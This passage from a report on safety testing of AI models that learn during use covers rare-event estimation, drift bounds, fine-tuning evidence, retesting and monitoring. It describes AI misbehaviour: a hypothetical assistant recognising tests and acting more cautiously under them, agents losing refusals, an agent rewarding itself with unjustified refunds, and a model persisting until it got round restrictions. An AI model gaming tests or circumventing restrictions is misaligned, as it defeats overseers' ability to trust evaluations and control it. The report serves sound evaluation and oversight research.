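These experiments measured failures during the conversation. To search for harmful states, the tester would end the conversation, save the state and base the reward on the model's answers to probes run from that state. If each attempt takes ten turns and 20 probes, 3,000 attempts need 90,000 answers from the tested model. A large developer could do this for short histories, but 3,000 attempts of 2,000 turns would take six million answers, not counting probes.

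### From a search to an estimate

Finding a failure through search doesn't show how common it is, a point that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make about red-teaming in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Multilevel splitting combines a guided search with an estimate of frequency. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

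Suppose one history in 10,000 reaches a harmful state. A tester who runs 4,000 histories will find 0.4 of them on average, and none 67% of the time. Splitting uses the same number of runs differently:

1. Choose three levels of the harm score below the harmful state, so that about one run in ten that reaches a level goes on to reach the next.
2. Run 1,000 histories from the fresh model. About 100 reach the first level. Save a snapshot of each as it does so.
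3. Start 1,000 new runs from these snapshots, about ten from each. About 100 reach the second level.
4. Do the same from the second level and then from the third, where about 100 runs reach the harmful state.
5. Multiply the four success rates.

If the numbers of successes are 104, 96, 110 and 91, the estimate is $0.104 \times 0.096 \times 0.110 \times 0.091$, or almost exactly one in 10,000. If the runs are independent, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to be equally precise.

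The runs aren't fully independent, because runs that start from the same snapshot share all the history before it. All the harmful histories could descend from a handful of the original 1,000 runs. The tester should repeat the whole procedure a few times and see how much the estimates differ.

The levels are also hard to place in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version, in which the algorithm sets each level from the scores it has just observed, for example so that the best tenth survive. It then copies the survivors and changes the copies at random so that they differ.

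Splitting works well only if the score rises on the way to the harmful state. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures are yes-or-no events, such as an agent deleting important data, with no obvious way to score partial progress. The ideal score would be the probability that the failure eventually happens. But at the start of a run, that probability is what the tester wants to estimate, and calculating it would mean considering every possible continuation. Even GPT-2 Small has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers.

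One practical score is the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer to a probe. If this rises from $10^{-9}$ in the fresh model to $10^{-5}$ after some history, the tester can detect the increase long before the model gives the answer. If a single message can take the model straight from an ordinary state to a harmful one, no score will rise beforehand, and most runs of the procedure will underestimate the probability of reaching a harmful state.

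Yang and colleagues instead use the importance sampling described earlier, drawing samples from a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in one of their three groups, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples from GPT-2 Small were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The trained copy can concentrate on the failures that are easiest to find and miss other ways for the event to happen, which makes the estimates unstable.

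Their method keeps the input fixed and estimates how often randomness in the model's output leads to the event. It would therefore suit a tester who has already found a suspicious state and wants to know how often a model in that state will fail. It doesn't estimate how often users reach the state.

Estimates of rare events are difficult to check. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on toxic stories written by a small model, with 14,336 samples for each method. For one event, the reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ came from 13 toxic stories in about a million plain samples, so its standard error is about 28% of its value. For histories of 2,000 turns, a million plain runs would require two billion answers.

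### Forecasting the worst case from ordinary samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures without searching for them. For a sample of queries, they measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a small elicitation probability.

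Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the sample. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the top query in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, so the formula halves it again with each further factor of ten. It predicts $10^{-2}$ for the top query in 10,000 and 0.1 for the top query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would very probably have shown no failures.

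In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the real value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

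Another of their experiments is closer to testing accumulated states. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, instructions that give a model a role such as a health assistant, and measured how often the model chose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such actions were off by 0.05 on average. No user was trying to cause harm, so the result suggests that the most extreme effects of ordinary variation in context can be predicted. But the questions were artificial, and a role is much simpler than months of memories.

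A tester could generate 1,000 histories, save the model's final state after each, and measure the probability that each state gives a harmful answer to each probe. The tester could then use these measurements to forecast the worst state among 100,000. Small probabilities also add up across many copies of a model. If each of 100,000 copies has a one-in-100,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, even though no copy is unusually dangerous.

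The forecast assumes that the sample and real use have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study users who change their queries in response to the model, and their largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude. They note that the sample may be too small to show how the extreme values behave. For example, a curve fitted to 1,000 histories would probably miss a separate basin that only one history in 50,000 reaches.

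### What a found history and a failed search prove

A single history that leads to a harmful state proves that the state is reachable, provided that the result holds up when the tester replays it. Finding such a history is useful even if it is very rare, as the case of the three aircraft shows.

Finding a history that leads to a harmful state doesn't prove that the state is common. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice. The probability of the exact history is little help, because every long conversation is extremely unlikely. If each of 20 messages has a probability of 0.1, the whole sequence has a probability of $10^{-20}$, but an enormous number of similar sequences might lead to the same state. The likelihood score in adaptive stress testing can therefore rank failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate. To estimate the rate roughly, the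 tester can load a snapshot from several turns before the harm and let a simulated user continue 1,000 times. If 300 of the runs reach the harmful state, reaching it doesn't depend on the exact wording of the last few messages. The tester still has to estimate how often users reach the point where the snapshot was taken.

A guided search that finds no harmful histories is weaker evidence of safety than a random sample of the same size that finds none. The random sample puts an upper limit on the rate of harmful histories, but the guided search doesn't, because it doesn't pick histories in proportion to how often they occur. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when their search found no near collision, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. In the crossing experiment, two methods found no collisions in a scenario where a third did, so relying on either of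 those two alone would have been misleading.

A tester can make a failed search more informative by measuring how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. For example, they might plant a harmful state in each of several test models and find that the search detects 90% of them. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the real model had such a state, a failed search should lower this to about 9%. This assumes the planted states are as hard to find as natural ones, which is difficult to establish.

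Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path can demonstrate an attack, but a repair has to hold wherever the harmful influence might become active again. The tester should therefore rerun the whole search from the repaired state, because replaying the known history checks only one path.

### Plausible users, attackers and harmless intentions

The plausibility limit determines what kind of failure a search finds. A fixed minimum for $P(h)$ unfairly excludes long histories, because every extra message lowers the probability. Comparing a history with real ones of the same length is better, for example by rejecting any that is less likely than 99% of them.

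The search can also exploit mistakes in the user simulator by choosing messages that the simulator rates as likely but people never write. Lee and colleagues had this problem with simulated pilots, who in some near collisions made sudden steep manoeuvres towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so these cases are even rarer than the simulator's probabilities implied. People should read the histories that a search finds before anyone decides how much they matter.

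An attacker chooses unlikely messages on purpose, so limiting the search to histories typical of ordinary users would exclude the ones the tester needs. Better limits are the number of messages the attacker can send and which parts of the state those messages can change. If all users share one state, the tester might let the attacker write 1% of the interactions and fill the rest with ordinary use. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest asking how easily an attacker could move a model from a benign state to a harmful one. One way to measure this is to start from each of several typical snapshots and record the fewest messages the search needs to reach a harmful state.

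Other harmful histories involve no attacker, as in the email agents whose ordinary work led to privacy violations. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that becomes skilled at exploiting software as a side effect of helping a security researcher with legitimate work. Chen and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which an agent keeps whatever helped with its last task without evidence that it is safe elsewhere. Their survey cites experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made web-browsing and physical agents less safe.

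The tester can make the search for histories that lead to harmful states much smaller by keeping every simulated user honest and varying only the mix of tasks, their order and the feedback. If a six-month history consists of one main kind of work per month, chosen from ten, there are a million possible plans. The tester could try a few hundred, continue from the snapshots with the highest harm scores, and then vary the individual conversations within the worst plans.

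## What a test of the fresh model shows about the used model

Generating long histories and searching them for harmful states is expensive, and a developer may have test results only for the fresh model. To apply them to the used model, the developer has to rely on an argument like this:

1. The fresh model passed the test.
2. Use moves the state only a limited distance from where it started.
3. A small change in the state causes only a small change in behaviour.
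4. So the used model would pass the test too.

A frozen model with no memory starts every session in state $z_0$, so the second premise is true at the start of each session and the third isn't needed. Once the state can change permanently, the conclusion depends on both premises.

### The CodeBot example

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how the argument could fail. CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, can give only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default.

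Barez describes three things that could happen over the next six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, many with good reason. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that refusing is usually a mistake and refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than those of ordinary users.

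CodeBot is hypothetical, and Barez says that continual learning at scale hasn't yet reached the leading models. The example shows that a used model could go wrong without an attacker, but not how likely this is.

Test recognition also differs from the other two failures, because a CodeBot that recognises tests would still pass them after six months. The conclusion of the four-step argument would then be true, but passing would no longer show how CodeBot treats ordinary users.

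### How far use can move the state

Suppose we can measure the distance between two states as a single number, and each interaction moves the state by at most 0.01. Suppose also that old changes decay by a factor of 0.9 with each new interaction. The distance $d_t$ from the fresh state then satisfies

$$d_{t+1} \le 0.9\,d_t + 0.01$$

The distance is at most 0.01 after one interaction, 0.019 after two, and about 0.065 after ten. It never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, however long the history. Without decay, it could reach 10 after 1,000 interactions.

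The figure of 10 is the worst case, in which every interaction moves the state in the same direction. If the changes went in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and the typical distance after 1,000 interactions would be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$. But ordinary use isn't random, because the users who object to CodeBot's refusals all push it in the same direction.

The total also depends on the size of each step, so decay alone doesn't keep it small. The halfway memory from earlier sections loses half its old value with each input, but one input can move it from 0 to 0.5. The same calculation gives a limit of $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1$, which is the whole range of the memory if its inputs lie between 0 and 1.

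*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls an agent's updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that the developer tested. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded and unreadable updates to the public, but might do so if open-source agents of this kind became much more capable than bounded ones. Barez suggests requiring deployed models to stay within some measurable distance of their tested state and to be retested if they drift too far. Such a rule would need a measure of distance that tracks behaviour.

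### Why a bound on the state is not enough

Suppose the state is a number $z$ that starts at 0, and the model refuses dangerous requests only while $z$ is below 0.05. An increase of 0.1 is enough to end the refusals. Whether 0.1 is small also depends on the units. If we measured the state in units 1,000 times as large, the same shift would be 0.0001, and the model would behave exactly as before.

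The tester therefore also needs a limit on how strongly behaviour depends on the state. Let $F(z)$ be the failure rate in state $z$, and let $L$ be the most that $F$ can change per unit of distance. Then

$$F(z) \le F(z_0) + L\,d$$

If $L$ is 0.05 and $d$ is at most 0.1, using the model can raise the failure rate by at most half a percentage point. No finite $L$ exists for the model that stops refusing at 0.05, because its behaviour jumps there.

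Even choosing a sensible measure of distance between text memories is hard. Moving a sentence from an agent's notes to its working rules adds no words, but the sentence may then affect every later task.

There is some evidence that behaviour changes little when weights change a little. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng and colleagues changed the weights of four popular open models along random directions and measured how safe the results were. They found a region around the original weights, which they called the safety basin, where the model stayed safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) sums up the finding as a model that is safe inside the basin and unsafe outside it. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition for two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$:

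$$\mathcal{B} = \{(\alpha,\beta) : S(\theta + \alpha \hat d_1 + \beta \hat d_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}},\; |\alpha| \le \epsilon_1,\; |\beta| \le \epsilon_2\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the distances moved in each direction, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the largest distances considered. $S$ is usually the share of attacks that succeed, so a lower value is safer.

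Learning doesn't move weights in random directions. In a model with eight billion weights, a random direction typically overlaps with any particular direction by only about one part in 90,000 (one divided by the square root of eight billion), so a random change would barely move the model along the direction that weakens its refusals. Training on complaints about refusals, however, might move it almost straight along that direction.

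*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) constructed one direction for safer behaviour and one for more dangerous behaviour, and moved models' weights along them. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score rose as the weights moved further in the safe direction. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already very safe, the effect was predictable only within a limited distance of the original weights. So the third premise may hold near the tested state but fail further away.

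A developer may not be able to protect a model's safety by freezing some of its weights because, as Barez points out, nothing separates its "safety weights" from its "capability weights". *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports that freezing part of a model during fine-tuning didn't preserve its safety adequately, and suggests that the relevant information is spread over many weights. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses harmful requests only when two weights add up to more than 1, and both are 0.8. Freezing the first doesn't help if training lowers the second to 0.1, because the sum falls to 0.9 and the model stops refusing.

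Behaviour can also change while a known part of the model stays almost the same. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited models' weights to change their behaviour and then fine-tuned them. In one case, the edit had suppressed refusals. Fine-tuning restored 69% of the original behaviour but reversed only about 1% of the edit, so the behaviour had returned through other changes to the model.

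This is a problem for Barez's suggestion to check whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive learning. If refusals can return while the edit that suppressed them stays in place, they can presumably also disappear while the mechanism a tester is watching stays intact. Barez acknowledges that mature tools for tracking such mechanisms through learning don't exist yet.

### Evidence from models that have changed

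Fine-tuned models provide the most direct evidence on whether safety results survive later changes. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions of general models. Harmless fine-tuning caused large and uneven changes in measured safety, and models often improved on some tests and got worse on others. This also weakens the first premise, since passing one safety test may not mean much if another would give a different result.

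*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* is the study closest to CodeBot's weakening refusals. Researchers trained open chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service. The average rate of strong refusals to adversarial requests then fell from 42.6% to single digits, and it fell most when the training data contained personal information. But these models refused fewer than half the requests even before this training, and they learned from all the messages in one deliberate training run, not over months of use.

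Some of the loss measured in such studies may not be a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety questions and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe could also depend on the benchmark and the judge. They therefore recommend measuring capability alongside safety.

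Self-evolving agents, which improve themselves through their own experience, are closer to the systems this argument is about. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models had set themselves. They tested each model every ten steps, and its share of safe answers fell gradually. They saw this kind of decline even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

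In another of their experiments, the model's weights stayed frozen. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of software tasks and wrote down strategies that had worked. The team then gave it requests for risky code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, while the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor fully complied. A test of the fresh agent would therefore have greatly overstated how often the used agent refuses risky requests.

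A customer service agent changed more suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 simulated rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then came to associate refunds with good ratings. A tester who had stopped at round 50 would have seen no warning. Each test had only ten questions, and the simulated ratings rewarded a bad habit, so the result doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

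The same caution applies to their test of seven leading models on 40 hand-written cases, each with a history of actions and feedback. On average, the models acted unsafely in about 72% of cases with that history and in none without it.

Memory doesn't always have such large effects. Among the designs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested, the gap from the agent without memory stayed nearly flat only for the one that keeps just the latest few items. That design comes closest to satisfying the second premise, because no old experience remains in its state.

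There is less evidence about models whose weights change during use, but *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that safety behaviour can weaken under test-time training.

There is also evidence that a fresh model's activations can help predict how it will change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave badly on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow one. The original models' activations, recorded while they read the test questions, predicted how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. Changing the training schedule did not make the models clearly better aligned at a similar fit to the training data. A tester might therefore learn from the fresh model's activations which subjects are most at risk, but would presumably need scores from some models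 that had already changed to build the predictor.

### When safety training is no longer the last change

Release tests have worked so far partly because safety training comes near the end of development, and nothing afterwards can undo it unless someone deliberately changes the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. Using the model then becomes another phase of training, which trains it to do well at whatever job it has. The post compares this to how people who are paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time.

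Developers can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, and a test of the fresh model can confirm that the knowledge is missing. But a continually learning model could pick up the same material during use. The post adds that a malicious user could supply it one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete fine-tuning dataset.

A developer could try to make safety training the last change to the model again. The post describes one possible way to do this, which is to give the model a small amount of training in its intended character every day before it goes back into use. The evidence that this would restore the tested behaviour is weak so far. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Daily training would still give the developer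 a fixed version to test each day.

### Arguments that the old test still counts

One objection is that accumulated notes seem to raise no new problem, because a used model whose memory is text is only a frozen model with a longer input. Frozen models already behave differently in different contexts, and testers have always had to draw conclusions about inputs they didn't try.

The objection is right about the model itself, but the coding agent's refusals fell by almost half even though its weights were frozen too. Ordinary tests therefore cover less of a frozen model's behaviour than people tend to assume, and the objection doesn't make them better evidence about a used model. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a similar reply to the related objection that nobody can test agents thoroughly anyway, because users keep building new set-ups around a model. They agree that better methods are needed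 there too, and see tests of long histories as one of them.

The cautious optimism about old audits in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* applies only to bounded memories kept as text. A developer can filter what the agent has kept and delete what looks dangerous, whereas Barez compares removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery. Deleting all the notes returns the agent to $z_0$, so the test of the fresh model still describes a version that the developer can go back to.

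These advantages make a bad state easier to find and undo, but they don't guarantee that the original score still applies. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Fine-tuning before release as a stand-in

Developers can also test changed versions of a model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues write that earlier tests of open-weight models had a "key flaw" because they covered only the released version, which other people can train further. The team therefore trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested those. Overall,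 the copies scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Work on open models has reached similar conclusions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that a model that passed its tests can have descendants that would fail them, and that no mechanism exists to test those descendants before people use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the whole distribution of possible later versions and treat testing after adversarial fine-tuning as necessary.

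For a model that learns during use, this method replaces the second and third premises with the single assumption that ordinary use won't teach the model more than the developer's deliberate training did. If a skilled team can't give a model a dangerous ability, months of ordinary conversations probably won't either. The assumption could fail if use supplies knowledge, tools or large amounts of data that the team didn't have.

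The method works less well for tendencies. Wallace and colleagues found that further training could reduce refusals of unsafe requests almost to zero without harming the model's abilities, but this doesn't show whether ordinary use would have the same effect. A better test would fine-tune several copies on different samples of ordinary use and measure how much each copy's behaviour changes. The booking service study did something close to this. Such a test would still leave out how a model's answers affect what users say next. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly object that testing fine-tuned versions before release ignores information about how a particular copy is used.

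### Tests of capabilities and tests of tendencies

After further training, a fresh model's safety results can go out of date while its capability results still roughly hold. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used harmless questions and answers to fine-tune models that take spoken input. For Kimi-Audio, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 53 percentage points on one benchmark, while accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points. Reasoning accuracy fell by 4 points in one of the other two models and rose by 0.7 points in the other. The models could still reason about as well as before, so the loss of safety wasn't part of a general breakdown. In *SPQR* (2025), output quality and how well a model followed prompts often stayed the same or improved after harmless fine-tuning, even as harmful behaviour returned. A developer who checked only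 the quality of a used model could miss the return of harmful behaviour.

One possible explanation is that a refusal is a choice between answers the model can already produce. Changing which answer it gives may take only a small adjustment, while adding an ability requires the model to learn something new.

The four possible results for a fresh model therefore support different expectations:

| Result for the fresh model | Reasonable expectation after use | How the expectation could fail |
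|---|---|---|
| It has an ability | It keeps the ability | New learning overwrites it, or a long context gets in the way |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | It still lacks it for some time | Use supplies the missing knowledge or tools |
| It usually behaves safely | Uncertain without further tests | A small change weakens its refusals |
| It often behaves unsafely | It probably still does | Its notes make it more cautious |

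In the last case the developer should fix the fresh model whatever happens later, because every new user starts with it.

A test can also measure a tendency when the tester thinks it measures an ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. That score could rise as soon as the refusals weakened, even if the model learned no more biology, so a developer who read the zero as a lack of knowledge would wrongly expect it to last. To find out what a fresh model can do, the developer needs to test a copy that doesn't refuse.

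The opposite mistake can make a used model look less capable than it is. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that had to use facts from earlier sessions, such as an amount that a user had renegotiated. Some agents recalled the new amount correctly but declined to act on it because they couldn't confirm that anyone had authorised the change. Their task scores fell even though their memories worked, and running the same model without memory helped to distinguish this caution from a memory failure. The result also shows that accumulated state can make a model more careful.

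### When the inference holds

The inference from the fresh model to the used one is valid if the tester can establish four things:

1. The fresh model passed with some margin to spare.
2. No history of the kind that the tester cares about can move the state further than a distance $D$.
3. The failure rate changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, including in the directions in which use moves the state.
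4. The used model will get the same kinds of requests, and have the same tools, as the fresh model had in the test.

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%. The fresh model gave 1,500 independent safe answers, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.2%. With $D = 0.1$ and $L = 0.05$, use can add at most 0.5 percentage points, so the used model fails at most 0.7% of the time and passes. If $L$ were 0.1, the used model's limit would be 1.2%, and the tester could no longer conclude that it passes. Without decay, $D$ would be 10 after 1,000 interactions, and the limit with $L = 0.05$ would be about 50%, too high to be useful.

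The third condition is the hardest to meet. Testers can compare snapshots to measure how much behaviour has changed per unit of distance so far, but the largest rate they observe is only a lower bound on $L$. In the customer service experiment, that bound would have been about zero until round 50.

A tester who can't establish $D$ and $L$ can use a track record instead. Suppose a developer has released 30 models with the same kind of memory, tested the fresh version of each and later a sample of its used copies, and found that all of them passed. If the next model is like a random draw from the same group, there is at most about a 10% chance, at 95% confidence, that its used copies will fail after its fresh version has passed. A new update rule would make this record much less relevant.

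## When a test result expires: retesting, monitoring and rules

Even a developer with good evidence about used copies has to decide how long to rely on it. A test result's validity period is the stretch of use over which the tester has good reason to believe the result still holds. For a frozen model, this lasts until the next release. In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez compares a test result for a model that learns from its users to something with a half-life, because every interaction could move the model further from the tested version. He wants regulators to require reports that state a validity horizon and what triggers a new test.

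An expired result means that nobody has current evidence about the model, not that the model has become unsafe. The half-life comparison also implies that validity declines steadily, which may be wrong. For example, the customer service agent in the previous section behaved well for 50 rounds and then collapsed within the next ten.

### What should end the validity period

Elapsed time is the easiest limit to check, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A user who sends 200 messages a day reaches 2,000 in ten days, while one who sends two a day needs almost three years. Models shared by all users can change even faster. According to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), the company Cursor updates one of its coding models several times a day.

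The number of interactions is a better limit because the tester can set it to the longest history tested. If the last snapshot tested came after 2,000 interactions, the result expires at 2,000. But a count gives every interaction equal weight, and one high rating for an unjustified refund may change an agent more than a thousand routine questions.

The tester can also retest when the state has moved a certain distance, as Barez suggests. For an assistant with written notes, the share of notes that have changed is easy to compute, but it can miss small changes that matter, as it can when used to choose when to take snapshots.

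Repeating a small set of probes at intervals on a read-only copy is the only one of these checks that measures behaviour. It takes more resources than the others, and it misses changes in anything the probes don't cover.

These checks have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. A result might expire after 2,000 interactions, after 90 days, when a fifth of the notes have changed, or when the copy fails too many probes, whichever comes first. The time limit is useful even for a copy that has barely changed, because its tools and the requests it receives may be different.

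### False alarms across thousands of copies

Suppose a developer has 10,000 user-specific copies and gives each one 50 probes a month. A healthy copy fails 2% of probes, or one a month on average. The developer runs a full retest on any copy that fails at least four.

A healthy copy fails four or more probes by chance about 1.8% of the time. If 20 of the copies have changed and now fail 20% of probes, the rule catches almost all of them but also flags about 177 healthy copies, so only one alarm in ten is real. Over a year of monthly checks, about one healthy copy in five raises at least one false alarm.

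A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but misses smaller changes. A second round of 200 new probes for the flagged copies works better:

| Rule | Healthy copies flagged | Changed copies found, if they fail 20% of probes | Changed copies found, if they fail 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 failures in 50 | 177 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| At least 7 failures in 50 | Fewer than 1 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
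| At least 4 in 50, then at least 10 in 200 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The second round needs about 39,000 answers, which adds only 8% to the 500,000 in the first. If the developer expects about 200 alarms in total and gets 300, something has probably changed for many copies at once, such as the software that condenses their notes.

This would be hard to do for every user, since fifty probes a month for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 60 billion answers. A developer could instead probe a random sample, which shows how common a problem is but doesn't protect the users outside the sample. It could also probe the copies that have changed most, or the ones a forecasting monitor rates as most at risk.

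Testing each user's copy of a model also means loading that user's private memories. Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for continuous monitoring, possibly of each user's own version, and warns that this could raise privacy concerns.

### Designs that keep a system testable

Developers can also keep test results valid for longer by limiting how the model changes, but each limit makes the model less useful or has some other drawback.

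Resetting a system every night keeps its history short, but the user then has to explain the same preferences every morning. In the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, the best system achieved about a quarter of the improvement possible from experience, and a reset before every problem would lose that gain. A reset loses no improvement if experience makes the system worse, as with the poker notes in the same benchmark.

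Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest "gated adaptation", which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where testers can reliably predict its behaviour. If the cap were 2,000 interactions, someone who sends 20 messages a day would reach it in 100 days. The assistant would then either stop learning, in which case it may keep planning for a project that has ended, or have to discard something old for each new thing it keeps.

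**Update rules that forget.** In the previous section's example, a decay factor of 0.9 kept the state within 0.1 of where it started. But with that factor, a memory loses half its strength in about seven interactions, so an allergy that the user mentioned once has almost vanished after 50. With a factor of 0.999, a memory takes about 700 interactions to lose half its strength, 100 times as long, but the state can also move 100 times as far, up to 10 from where it started.

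A developer can also choose what the system tries to learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect a system that seeks out new experiences to be more sensitive to small differences, though it also visits states that testers would otherwise miss. A system that avoids surprise should be more stable but could get stuck in a bad pattern.

**A test before each update.** A developer can test each proposed update on a copy of the model and apply it only if the copy passes a set of probes. This delays learning and rejects some good updates by chance. Harmful updates can also pass, and the risk grows with the number proposed. If each harmful update has a 10% chance of passing and the system proposes 22 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.

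Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable. If the problem started a month ago, rolling back to an earlier snapshot also removes everything useful the copy has learned since. The user would lose that learning even if the alarm were false.

Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned during use. A developer could then restore the model from, say, a month earlier and replay the interactions without the harmful ones. The order of the interactions and the model's new answers can affect the result, so the rebuilt copy would need its own test. Logging doesn't limit what the model can learn, but it requires storing users' interactions for longer, including ones they may want to delete.

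### When a model learns from its tests

Barez describes frequent retesting as making evaluation part of the training distribution. The model could learn to pass tests instead of learning to behave safely. Testing only saved copies of the model prevents this, but an outside auditor who has to question the live system through its normal interface adds every test question to the system's history.

Test results can also influence a model that never saw the probes. A developer who uses the same 50 probes to decide which updates to keep will gradually collect updates that do well on those 50. After 100 rounds, a perfect score may be a poor guide to how the model handles other questions. Developers can reduce this risk by regularly replacing these probes and keeping a second set that they never use to decide on updates. If the score on the first set improves while the score on the second doesn't,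 the system has probably adapted to the test.

### OpenAI's paused long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model trained to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI found the behaviour after giving staff limited, monitored access to the model. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, in one case for an hour until it found a way round. In some runs, each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

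OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole runs and can interrupt them. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it hadn't seen any serious circumvention since.

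The tests were shorter than the real runs, which could explain these failures more simply than learning or memory would. The account doesn't attribute them to either. OpenAI writes that an evaluation should match the length of real runs, so the old results would have expired before staff started the long runs if there had been a limit based on history length.

The evidence for the repair is limited. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, and the team tested the safeguards on the same kind of incident that prompted them. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. However, it reports that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned to pass them.

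### The EU AI Act and declared ranges of change

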